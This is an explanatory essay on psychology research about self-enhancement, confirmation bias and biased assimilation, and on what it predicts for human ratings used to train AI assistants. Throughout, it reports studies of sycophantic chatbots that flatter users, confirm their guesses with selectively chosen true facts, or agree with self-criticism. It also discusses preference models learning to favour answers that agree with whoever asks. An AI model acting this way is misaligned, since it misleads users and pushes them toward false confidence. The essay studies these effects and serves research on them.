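Most people think well of themselves, so the desire for praise explains most behaviour well enough. Even students with very low self-esteem rated themselves above average on most of the attributes in the 1989 survey. But experiments can't separate the desire for praise from the desire for confirmation unless they measure how participants see themselves. Kwang and Swann note that only one of the six experiments in Sedikides's 1993 paper did this. That experiment found the two motives about equally strong.

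A third possibility is that people choose confirming feedback because they think it is more likely to be right. *Says Who?* describes two experiments with 342 adults that varied who supposedly gave the feedback. When it came from a student, people preferred feedback that matched their self-views. When it came from an experienced psychologist, the preference disappeared, and in one experiment it reversed. If people wanted confirmation for its own sake, they should have preferred it at least as strongly when it came from a psychologist.

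### Whether depressed people want rejection

Psychologists disagree about why depressed people so often end up with people who reject them. James Coyne suggested in 1976 that they badly want reassurance and ask for it so often that they drive people away. On this view, they may expect rejection but don't want it. Giesler and colleagues argue instead that depressed people seek out critics who share their low opinion of themselves.

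Giesler and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which people with negative self-views were pleased by favourable feedback and upset by unfavourable feedback, but still asked for more of the unfavourable kind. In another experiment, mildly depressed people asked more about their weaknesses after positive feedback than after negative feedback. These results are hard to explain if depressed people only want reassurance.

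People can want criticism without wanting rejection. In a 1999 experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, participants thought that the critical evaluator was likely to reject them. Those with negative self-views preferred the favourable evaluator more strongly than those with positive self-views did (Kwang and Swann calculate a correlation of -0.62 for self-verification). People with negative self-views may want someone who sees their faults but doesn't reject them.

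The claim that more depressed people try to confirm their depressed identity is still disputed. *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect* (Hart, Cease and colleagues, 2023) calls it controversial, and also cites recent evidence that people with more severe depression change what they report about themselves to seem depressed.

The two accounts predict different behaviour with a chatbot. If Coyne is right, depressed users will rate reassuring answers highly and keep asking for more, which a chatbot can supply for much longer than a friend can. If Swann is right, many of them will find the reassurance unconvincing and prefer answers that confirm their belief that they have failed.

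### Tests with computers and algorithms

No published experiment seems to have measured people's self-views and then compared their reactions to a flattering chatbot and a critical one. The students in the first 1989 experiment asked for criticism of their weaknesses even though they believed the feedback would come from a computer. But the computer didn't really analyse them, and they didn't have a conversation with it.

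More recent experiments in which the feedback came from non-human sources found nearly the opposite. In *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, 58 psychology students in Israel rated their own traits. About a week later, they took short questionnaires on 16 of these traits and received fake scores, which either matched their self-ratings or differed by about 30 points out of 100. They could then give up part of a cash bonus to raise or lower their chance of retaking each questionnaire. On average, they paid to retake questionnaires whose scores differed from their self-ratings and to avoid retaking those whose scores matched. They gave up the most money, 15.7% of the possible bonus, to retake questionnaires on which they had scored lower than they rated themselves.

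Participants may have retaken the test because they thought their score was wrong, as they rated the contradictory scores as much less accurate. A further experiment tried to rule this out. Fifty students had two seconds to choose between seeing a trait score from a supposedly validated algorithm and seeing their own earlier self-rating. They chose the algorithm 89% of the time when both options paid the same, and 74% of the time when the algorithm paid less.

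This is good evidence that people are curious about how an algorithm judges them. It is weaker evidence against self-verification, because people learn nothing from seeing their own rating again but do learn something from hearing that someone else agrees with it. Neither experiment selected people who held firmly negative views of themselves.

The closest result with chatbots is about personality. UX Magazine's *Your Users Know It's a Machine* describes an experiment in which 64% of people preferred a chatbot that mirrored their own personality to one with the opposite. People may like a chatbot that resembles them without wanting it to agree with their opinion of themselves.

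### What this predicts about ratings

If the 1990 results carry over to chatbots, users with negative self-views should be more likely to give a compliment a thumbs-up when they rate it immediately than when they think about it first. The delay should matter less for users with positive self-views, since the compliment fits what they already think. A company could test this by asking users how good they think their work is before they see the feedback, then having some rate the feedback at once and others a minute later.

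Asking users how an answer made them feel should favour praise more than asking them whether it was accurate. In the meta-analysis, self-enhancement was clearly stronger than self-verification for feelings, but not for judgments of accuracy.

An assistant could also earn approval by agreeing with a user's self-criticism, so sycophancy need not be cheerful. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she is hopeless at interviews and asks whether to withdraw a job application. The assistant could agree that interviews aren't her strength and suggest withdrawing, or it could point out that two companies have recently invited her back for a second interview. If she is certain that she is hopeless, she may find the first answer more perceptive and rate it higher, even though it makes her miserable.

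A preference model trained on such ratings could learn to favour praise for users who sound confident and criticism for users who don't. Average ratings could hide this problem, because if most users think well of themselves, praise will still get higher ratings overall.

This prediction is less certain than the one about quick ratings. A user who calls herself hopeless may be hoping that someone will disagree, and people with only slightly negative self-views don't seem to prefer criticism. In *Self-esteem, epistemic needs, and responses to social feedback* (Hoplock, Stinson and colleagues, 2018), people with lower self-esteem who had just received positive feedback then wanted positive and negative feedback equally. It may be safer to predict that such users won't prefer praise than to predict that they will prefer criticism. In one of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues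 studied, raters tended to reject answers that validated users' unsupported beliefs about themselves.

On the other hand, self-verification was stronger in relationships where people had little reason to fear rejection, and a chatbot can't leave the user. Users may also trust an assistant less than they would an experienced psychologist. If so, *Says Who?* suggests that they will be more likely to prefer feedback that matches their self-views.

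Some safety researchers already count this kind of agreement as a harm. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) graded chatbots' answers to 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum for seven risks, including reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself. They judged each answer by its likely effect on a vulnerable person, regardless of tone, so an answer that gently agrees with a starving user that she is too fat could count as high-risk.

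An assistant can agree with part of a person's self-criticism and still offer praise. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that people with negative self-views may accept praise more easily from someone who also acknowledges some of their faults. The assistant could tell the job applicant that her answers about salary were weak, but that two companies still wanted to see her again.

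## Wason's number task and its repetition with a chatbot

People also favour confirming evidence on questions that have nothing to do with them. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, which means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) writes that people usually do this without noticing, unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. He also distinguishes biased reasoning with a motive from biased reasoning without one. A father who can't bear to think his son cheated has a motive for trusting evidence that clears his son. Someone guessing the rule behind three numbers has no such motive, but may still look mostly for evidence that fits the guess.

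### Guessing the rule

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers (triples), along with their reasons for choosing them. After each triple, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he said so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

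One 19-year-old student began with 8-10-12, explaining that she had added two each time. That sequence fitted the rule, as did 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. She then wrongly announced that the rule was to start with any number and keep adding two.

Every triple that rises by two also rises, so she was certain to hear yes whether the rule was "rising by two" or "any rising numbers". Her test of 1-3-5 did show that the numbers needn't be even. Suppose that before trying it she gave "rising by two" a probability of 40%, "consecutive even numbers" 40% and "any rising numbers" 20%. The yes rules out "consecutive even numbers", so "rising by two" goes up to 67% and "any rising numbers" to 33%. She is right to be more confident in her guess, but it is still twice as likely as the true rule, and testing more triples that rise by two wouldn't change that ratio.

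She could find her mistake only by trying a triple that broke her own rule but fitted the correct one, such as 2-4-7. Trying 6-4-2 would not have helped, because it breaks both rules. After her first wrong answer, she announced three more rules, all about evenly spaced numbers. Then she tried 1-4-9, was told it fitted, and found the correct rule after 17 minutes.

Only six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. Ten of the 13 with one wrong rule were right on their next attempt, and the other three made no further announcement. The six who were right first time had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong. Students didn't always abandon a rule after Wason told them it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next triple they tried still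 fitted it.

Wason thought it possible that some of these students expected a puzzle with only one sensible answer, like the number series in intelligence tests. He thought it less likely that they had announced a rule just so they could leave, because they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. It is also hard to tell from the triples people choose what they are trying to do. Nickerson describes Wetherick's 1962 objection that someone who tries 3-5-7 may want to confirm "rising by two" or to rule out "even numbers".

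### When looking for a yes makes sense

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that Wason's students were using a generally sensible method that fails in this task. The method, which they call the positive test strategy, is to test a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a yes. Whether this can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the correct rule. The table shows the possibilities for someone who guesses "rising by two".

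| True rule | The guess is | Testing triples that fit the guess | Testing triples that break the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Too narrow | Never exposes the mistake | 2-4-7 gets a yes, which exposes it |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1-3-5 gets a no, which exposes it | 4-6-2 gets a yes, which exposes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1-3-5 gets a no, which exposes it | Never exposes the mistake |
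| Falling numbers | Entirely wrong | Any triple gets a no, which exposes it | 6-4-2 gets a yes, which exposes it |
| Rising by two | Correct | Always gets a yes | Always gets a no |

The starting triple rules out falling numbers in Wason's task, but outside the laboratory people can be in any of these situations without knowing which one. Klayman and Ha describe a manufacturer who believes television is the way to advertise. If any visual medium would work, the television commercials will succeed and the manufacturer will never learn that magazine advertisements would work too. If only prime-time television works, some of the commercials will fail and expose the mistake.

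Positive tests are especially good for studying rare things. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory picks out 10 people, four of whom have it. If she examines someone the theory picks out, she has a 60% chance of finding a healthy person and learning that the theory is wrong. The theory also misses six patients, but they are among the 990 people it doesn't pick out, so examining one of those 990 gives her only a 0.6% chance of finding a mistake.

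More generally, if a theory picks out as many cases as actually have the property, it makes equal numbers of both kinds of mistake. A positive test is then (1-p)/p times as likely as a negative test to find a mistake, where p is the proportion of cases that have the property. In the town, p is 0.01, so the factor is 99. Positive tests are more likely to find a mistake whenever p is below one half.

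About one in six triples picked from a large range rises, so rising triples are fairly rare too. Positive tests fail in Wason's task because "rising by two" covers far fewer triples than the true rule. He chose 2-4-6 so that students would make this kind of guess.

People can also do well at the task without becoming more willing to prove themselves wrong. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues, who labelled rising triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Participants made even fewer tests that they expected to fail, but they found the rule much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. If they had mainly been protecting their first guess, changing the labels shouldn't have helped so much.

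So people can end up with one-sided evidence even when they don't want to be flattered. The student who tried 8-10-12 had formed her hypothesis only a few minutes earlier and had nothing to gain from it being true. The problem can occur without self-enhancement or self-verification, though they may make it worse when the belief is about oneself.

### Examples drawn from the learner's own guess

Wason's students chose their own triples, but someone who asks a chatbot about a hunch lets the chatbot choose the evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out what happens if the chatbot chooses examples that fit the hunch. They assume that the learner is perfectly rational except that she thinks the examples come from the world, when they come from her own hypothesis.

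Suppose the true rule is "any even numbers", and a learner thinks this and "even numbers rising by two" are equally likely. Suppose also that a quarter of the even triples a chatbot might show rise by two. She tells the chatbot her guess that the numbers rise by two, and it shows her 8-10-12. Every example would rise by two if her guess were right, but only one in four would under the true rule. The example is therefore four times as likely if she is right, and her confidence rises from 50% to 80%. If she repeats her guess and gets two more examples like it, her confidence rises to 94% and then 98%.

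An impartial chatbot would choose at random from all even triples. Each example would then have a 75% chance of breaking her rule, and three in a row would fit it less than 2% of the time.

Other learners start by guessing "any even numbers". A quarter of them see a triple that happens to rise by two and become 80% confident in the wrong rule. The rest see a triple that doesn't and give up the wrong rule entirely. If half of all learners make each guess, their average confidence in the wrong rule after one example is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0.25 × 80% = 50%, the same as before the example. Individual learners have become more certain without the group getting closer to the truth.

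Batista and Griffiths prove in three steps that this holds for any set of hypotheses. In the proof, p(h) is the learner's confidence in a hypothesis h after her first observation, and p(d|h) is the probability of seeing example d if h is true.

- The learner states a guess, g, with probability p(g), and the chatbot picks an example that fits it, with probability p(d|g). Adding up over all possible guesses, the probability that she sees d is m(d) = Σ p(d|g)p(g).
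- She updates by Bayes' rule, so her new confidence in h is p(d|h)p(h)/m(d). The denominator is the same m(d), because the chatbot has in effect drawn its examples from her own expectations.
- To get her average new confidence, multiply this by m(d) and add up over all examples. The two m(d) terms cancel, which leaves p(h) Σ p(d|h). The probabilities of all possible examples add up to one, so the answer is p(h), her original confidence.

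The true rule doesn't appear in the learner's calculation, so she can't learn about it. She would avoid the error if she knew how the chatbot picked its examples, since she would then expect to see 8-10-12 whether or not her guess was right. Wason's student did know how her triples were picked, because she picked them herself. A learner who thinks the chatbot is impartial has better reason to become confident than the student did, and is more badly misled.

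### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 adults, who played a version of Wason's game with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. This time the rule was "all three numbers must be even". Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them two more triples, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions.

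| Chatbot | What it did | Discovered the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Showed even triples from a fixed list, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Showed even triples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about which triples to show | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Showed even triples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
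| Default | Ran the game with no instructions about praise or which triples to show | 5.9% |

People who used the default chatbot discovered the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random triples. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 points with the rule-confirming one, but fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming one and 56.8 points with random triples.

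The gap between the default chatbot and random triples is too large to be due to chance. People who saw random triples were more likely to quit, and 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot. Even if everyone who quit had failed, about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule.

The other comparisons are weaker. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted it. The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one by 8.2 points, which was barely significant on a one-sided test. They also conclude that the default and confirming chatbots were equivalent, but they counted any difference in discovery of less than 11.9 points as equivalent, a margin wider than the gap they report between the default and disconfirming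 chatbots.

The results for confidence are much clearer. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. Random triples were better at showing people that they were wrong than at helping them find the rule, since about 70% of those who saw random triples still failed.

The triples people saw probably mattered more than the praise, which doesn't seem to have stopped them from finding the rule. The agreeable chatbot's users found it at least as often as the default chatbot's users, although the numbers are small, at roughly 12 people and six out of about 100 in each group. As the table of true rules shows, someone who guessed "rising by two" could have discovered the mistake by proposing 1-3-5 and being told that it didn't fit. But participants couldn't propose triples, and a chatbot that shows only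 even triples rising by two will never show 1-3-5.

It isn't clear why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Training on ratings may have taught it to agree, but Batista and Griffiths also suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. A chatbot that shows 8-10-12 has said nothing false, so a definition of sycophancy that requires agreement with a false claim might not cover this behaviour.

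### Rating an answer that leaves something out

If a user can't tell that an answer omits the evidence against her view, she may honestly rate it as informative. Batista and Griffiths didn't ask participants to rate the chatbot, but Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked people to rate a chatbot's answers in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They had 793 participants ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some received a narrow answer to their question and others a broader one that covered several points of view, but participants weren't told about this difference. The two groups came away with different beliefs about ageing but rated the answers about equally useful and relevant.

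Only 7% of these people said they had worded their question to find support for what they already believed, and leaving them out didn't change the result. In another of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people who thought a food was healthy tended to type search terms about its benefits. This is a positive test, and a search engine or chatbot that answers exactly what it is asked will usually return results that support the belief.

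Equal ratings wouldn't teach an assistant to prefer or avoid narrow answers, so an assistant that already gives them for some other reason could go on doing so. If users find contradiction frustrating, as the number of people who quit after seeing random triples suggests, ratings might even favour confirming examples.

Asking people to think harder about what they are reading helps only partly. Leung and Urminsky had people search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked some of them beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their minds. The question roughly halved the gap in beliefs between the two groups. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes a similar result from an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke. People estimated an average from several numbers but saw only some of them, and a reminder to consider the missing numbers halved the number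 of people who ignored them.

Perfect reasoning may not protect people from false beliefs when a chatbot selects facts that support what they say. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the chatbot had two true facts and could report the one that best supported what the user had just said. Some simulated users became at least 99% confident of something false, and this happened more often when the chatbot chose facts this way than when it chose them at random.

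Users who knew that the chatbot might be selective were misled much less often than users who didn't, but still slightly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. These wary users were misled more often by a chatbot that reported only true facts than by one that also made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence than made-up ones do.

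A rater who checks the sentences of such an answer one by one will find them all true. To mark it down, she has to know what it should have included. Comparing two answers can help, since a rater who sees 8-10-12 in one and 2-8-14 in the other may realise that the numbers needn't rise by two. Comparing them won't help if the same assistant wrote both and both confirm her guess.

### How much the game resembles advice

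People who want advice usually know something about the subject already, and they can ask for objections or look elsewhere. Participants in the chatbot experiment had only three triples as evidence, and most finished in under six minutes. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task is abstract and low-stakes. They expect firmly held political or social beliefs to be harder to shift, but add that the effect could be stronger for such beliefs if companies have trained their models to avoid giving offence.

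Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found nearly the opposite result with more realistic choices. About 1,500 Americans faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they decided alone. On problems with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate.

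The most likely reason is that almost four in ten of the chatbot's arguments still went against the user's leaning. One good objection can change a decision, just as one counterexample can refute a guess in the number game, where the default chatbot seems to have offered too few counterexamples. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to be more supportive, its moderating effect shrank, but people still didn't end up further apart than when they decided alone.

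Users also rated the more supportive version as less useful, so they can sometimes tell when an answer is one-sided. This is easier to notice with arguments than with examples. Someone choosing an investment knows there must be a case against it and may notice if the answer leaves it out, but someone who sees 8-10-12 gets no hint that 2-8-14 would also have fitted the rule.

The number game is probably a better model of conversations in which people bring a theory and ask for examples. A man who suspects that red wine gives him headaches might ask a chatbot whether this happens to other people. The chatbot can truthfully tell him that many people get headaches after red wine. Unless it also asks how often he gets them after white wine or no wine, he will probably become more certain of his theory.

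## How prior opinion affects judgments of evidence

The man with the headaches mostly sees evidence that fits his theory. But people who see evidence on both sides can still favour their own side, because they judge the evidence they agree with to be better. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) demonstrated it in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* with an experiment about the death penalty. Of the classic experiments, this one is probably the closest to rating an AI assistant's answers.

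### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which finding, so the comparison between states supported deterrence for some students and contradicted it for others. If opponents of the death penalty had distrusted comparisons between states, this would have lowered their ratings of both findings equally. Lord and colleagues also varied the order of the two findings.

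*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure and reuses it with updated materials. In one of its texts, the murder rate was higher in the state with the death penalty in eight out of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Critics complained that ten other pairs might have given a different result, and the supposed researchers replied that seven of ten new comparisons had shown the same pattern. The Stanford students read similar criticisms before they rated each study's quality and how convincing it was, on a scale from -8 to 8.

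| Rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | -2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | -1.6 | -0.3 |
| How convincing the study that found deterrence was | 1.4 | -2.1 |
| How convincing the study that found none was | -1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters and opponents both thought the study they agreed with was better and more convincing. Opponents weren't impressed by either study, but they still rated the quality of the one they agreed with 1.8 points higher. When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people in 2014, the gap in quality ratings was 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents.

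The researchers asked the students how good each study was, not whether they liked it or agreed with it, but the students' ratings still followed their opinions. The task was much like asking a rater which of two AI answers is better. Unlike the participants in the MIT experiment, the students weren't reading anything flattering or insulting about themselves. But Lord and colleagues chose students with strong views, which is an important difference from most AI ratings. Someone who asks a chatbot how to bleed a radiator, for example, probably has no strong opinion about the answer.

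### Learning from evidence while rating it badly

The experiment is also famous for suggesting that mixed evidence drives people further apart. By the end, supporters reported being 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against it.

This result has held up much less well than the finding about ratings. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people from a moderate position to a more extreme one. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found that people's opinions moved apart when it measured those opinions before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. Guess and Coppock also point out that Lord and colleagues had no control group, because everyone in their study got the same mixed evidence.

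Guess and Coppock fixed this in a larger experiment with nearly 700 people by randomly varying how many studies for and against deterrence each person read. People's beliefs moved toward the evidence, whichever side they started on. Among conservatives, each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

People can mark a study down and still learn from it. AI assistants are trained on people's ratings, not their later beliefs, so an answer that corrects a user could change her mind a little and still be rated lower than one that agrees with her.

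### Looking harder at unwelcome results

The Stanford students began to resist unwelcome evidence only after they had read about it in detail. Opponents of the death penalty said they had moved 0.4 points towards it after reading only the results of the study that found deterrence, but 0.9 points against it after reading the details and criticisms.

According to Edwards and Smith (1996), Lord and colleagues suggested that people take agreeable arguments at face value but scrutinise disagreeable ones. A reader who agrees with a study comparing pairs of states might not wonder whether ten other pairs would have given a different result. If she disagrees, she looks for a flaw, and since almost every study has flaws, she finds one. Scientific training doesn't seem to prevent this. Koehler (1993) found that science graduate students and practising scientists rated research reports more favourably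 when they agreed with the conclusions.

People may also need more evidence to accept bad news than good news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes two experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. In one, participants used a saliva test strip to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They examined an unwelcome result more critically than a welcome one.

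In the other experiment, as Decision Science News describes it, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something nice to say. A user might likewise accept an assistant's answer after one reading if she likes it, but keep checking an answer she dislikes until she finds a mistake.

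Most people think they are healthy, though, so an unwelcome test result is usually also surprising. It makes sense to double-check a surprising result even if you have no preference about what it is.

### How large the effect is

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 Americans. In each experiment, people judged information that was as similar as possible except for which political side it favoured. For example, in a 2003 experiment by Cohen, Democrats and Republicans thought better of a welfare policy when they believed their own party supported it.

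The average correlation between political agreement and favourable judgment was 0.245, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.5. It was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 64% chance that a random rating of politically agreeable information is higher than a random rating of politically disagreeable information. The lean towards agreement in real preference data is smaller, presumably because most questions to chatbots have nothing to do with politics.

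*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments that help compare the effect of agreement with the effect of argument quality. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked people to rate arguments about political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones relied on flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to tradition.

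Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument made about three times as much difference as its quality. This ratio depends partly on the arguments used, since quality would probably have mattered more if the bad arguments had been worse.

In another experiment, some arguments mixed evidence for a claim with evidence against it. The left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

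### When it is reasonable to doubt contrary evidence

A gap in ratings can appear even when people aren't protecting their opinions. An astronomer who reads in a study that the Moon is hollow should doubt the study, because she has very good reasons to think the Moon is solid. Baron and Jost made this objection to the meta-analysis, arguing that the experiments measured rational updating rather than bias. Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019).

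Suppose half of all studies of the death penalty are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are flawed and reach it only half the time. A woman is 90% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, and then reads a study that found it does. She thinks a sound study had a 10% chance of finding this, and a flawed one a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the study is sound is:

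(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%

If the study had found no deterrence, the probability would be:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%

Someone who is 90% sure of a claim would rate a study that supports it much higher than a similar study that contradicts it, even if she had no wish to be right. Someone who was 90% sure of the opposite would reverse the ratings, and he would be reasoning just as well.

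She thinks the study is probably flawed, but it still raises the probability she gives to deterrence from 10% to 25%. Guess and Coppock found the same combination of distrust and movement towards the evidence.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that mixed evidence can make rational people more certain of opposite views. In its example, a woman named Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. She assumes that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect.

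Alice then reads one study that found deterrence and one that didn't. The probability of that pair of results is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if the experts are wrong, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% if they are right. The disagreement between the studies is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, the probability she gives to deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. Someone with the opposite beliefs would become more confident that there is no deterrence.

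Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that the Stanford students reasoned like this. Dorst points out a limit to the explanation in *Rational Polarization*. On standard Bayesian assumptions, people can't rationally expect new evidence to push them towards a particular view, because if they did, they should already hold that view more strongly. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if some of those assumptions are wrong.

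Ditto and colleagues accept that explanations based on prior beliefs are very hard to exclude, but argue that these explanations become less plausible when researchers match the information closely and ask about its quality instead of its conclusion. Asking about quality helps less than it seems to, since the woman in the example above was judging quality when she came up with 17% and 64%. Matching is more useful when people can see everything they need to judge. A study can have hidden flaws, such as errors in the data, and a surprising result is a reason to suspect them. An argument is less likely to have hidden flaws because its reasoning is on the page. This makes it harder to justify the different ratings that Deans-Browne and Singmann found for nearly identical sentences.

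The gap in ratings is probably only partly reasonable, and the experiments don't show how much of it is. The effect on AI training can be the same either way, because a user who is 90% sure of something false can reason well and still mark down a correct answer.

The cause matters more for finding a remedy. If users mark down contrary answers because they find them implausible, a good track record should help. If the woman in the example thought that 90% of an assistant's answers were sound, instead of half, she would give a contrary answer a 64% chance of being sound, instead of 17%. She would still rate an agreeable answer higher, at 94%. If users mark down contrary answers to protect their opinions, a better track record may help less.

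### Chatbots that agree and disagree

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, to test how people judge chatbots that take a side on politics. They report the results in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design of each experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

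In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some talked about gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

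Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. They had reason to think the disagreeing chatbots were biased, since those had instructions to challenge them, but they missed that the agreeing chatbots were just as deliberately set up to take sides. People seem to judge each other in a similar way. When Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a website about morality, Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse.

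The chatbots had a small effect on opinions. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while the disagreeing one made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to.

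In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. They used three models this time (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. How much people enjoyed talking to a chatbot depended mainly on whether it validated them.

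A supporter of gun control will probably enjoy talking to a chatbot more if it tells her that her view is thoughtful. Her view is more likely to become more extreme if the chatbot gives her five statistics in favour of gun control and none against. Training an assistant to stop complimenting people's opinions could therefore make it less enjoyable to use without making it less one-sided.

People may not always see a chatbot as biased when it fails to take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied conversations about personal conflicts and counted how often participants described the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. Participants did so in 7% of comments about a sycophantic AI and 8% of comments about a non-sycophantic one, not a significant difference. Since so few people raised the subject, this result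 is weak evidence of what the others thought. But it suggests that some people mistake agreement for objectivity outside politics too.

### What this predicts about ratings

Raters' scores will probably still depend on whether they agree with a response, even if they are asked to rate "accuracy" or "quality" instead of what they like. Lord and colleagues asked students about quality, and the students' answers still followed their opinions.

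Asking people to rate an assistant's manner and accuracy separately might still help a little. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and a very sycophantic one 4.47. If people can express annoyance in a respect rating, it may affect their accuracy rating less. Separate ratings wouldn't help when people honestly think a one-sided answer is fair.

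Recruiting raters from both political sides should do more to offset bias in outside raters' judgments than in users'. If half the outside raters support gun control and half oppose it, their preferences should roughly cancel out, since liberals and conservatives are about equally biased. Users' preferences don't cancel out this way, because each user rates answers to her own questions. If those questions reveal her opinions, a preference model could learn to favour answers that agree with whoever is asking.

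A company could test the prediction by asking people for their opinions on several topics and then showing them pairs of answers that are equally well supported but reach opposite conclusions. It would ask half of them which answer they prefer and the other half which is more accurate. If asking about accuracy removes the effect of opinion, the second group should choose the answer they agree with only about half the time. The death penalty experiment suggests that they will choose it more often, especially on topics they feel strongly about.

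## What people choose to read when they already hold an opinion

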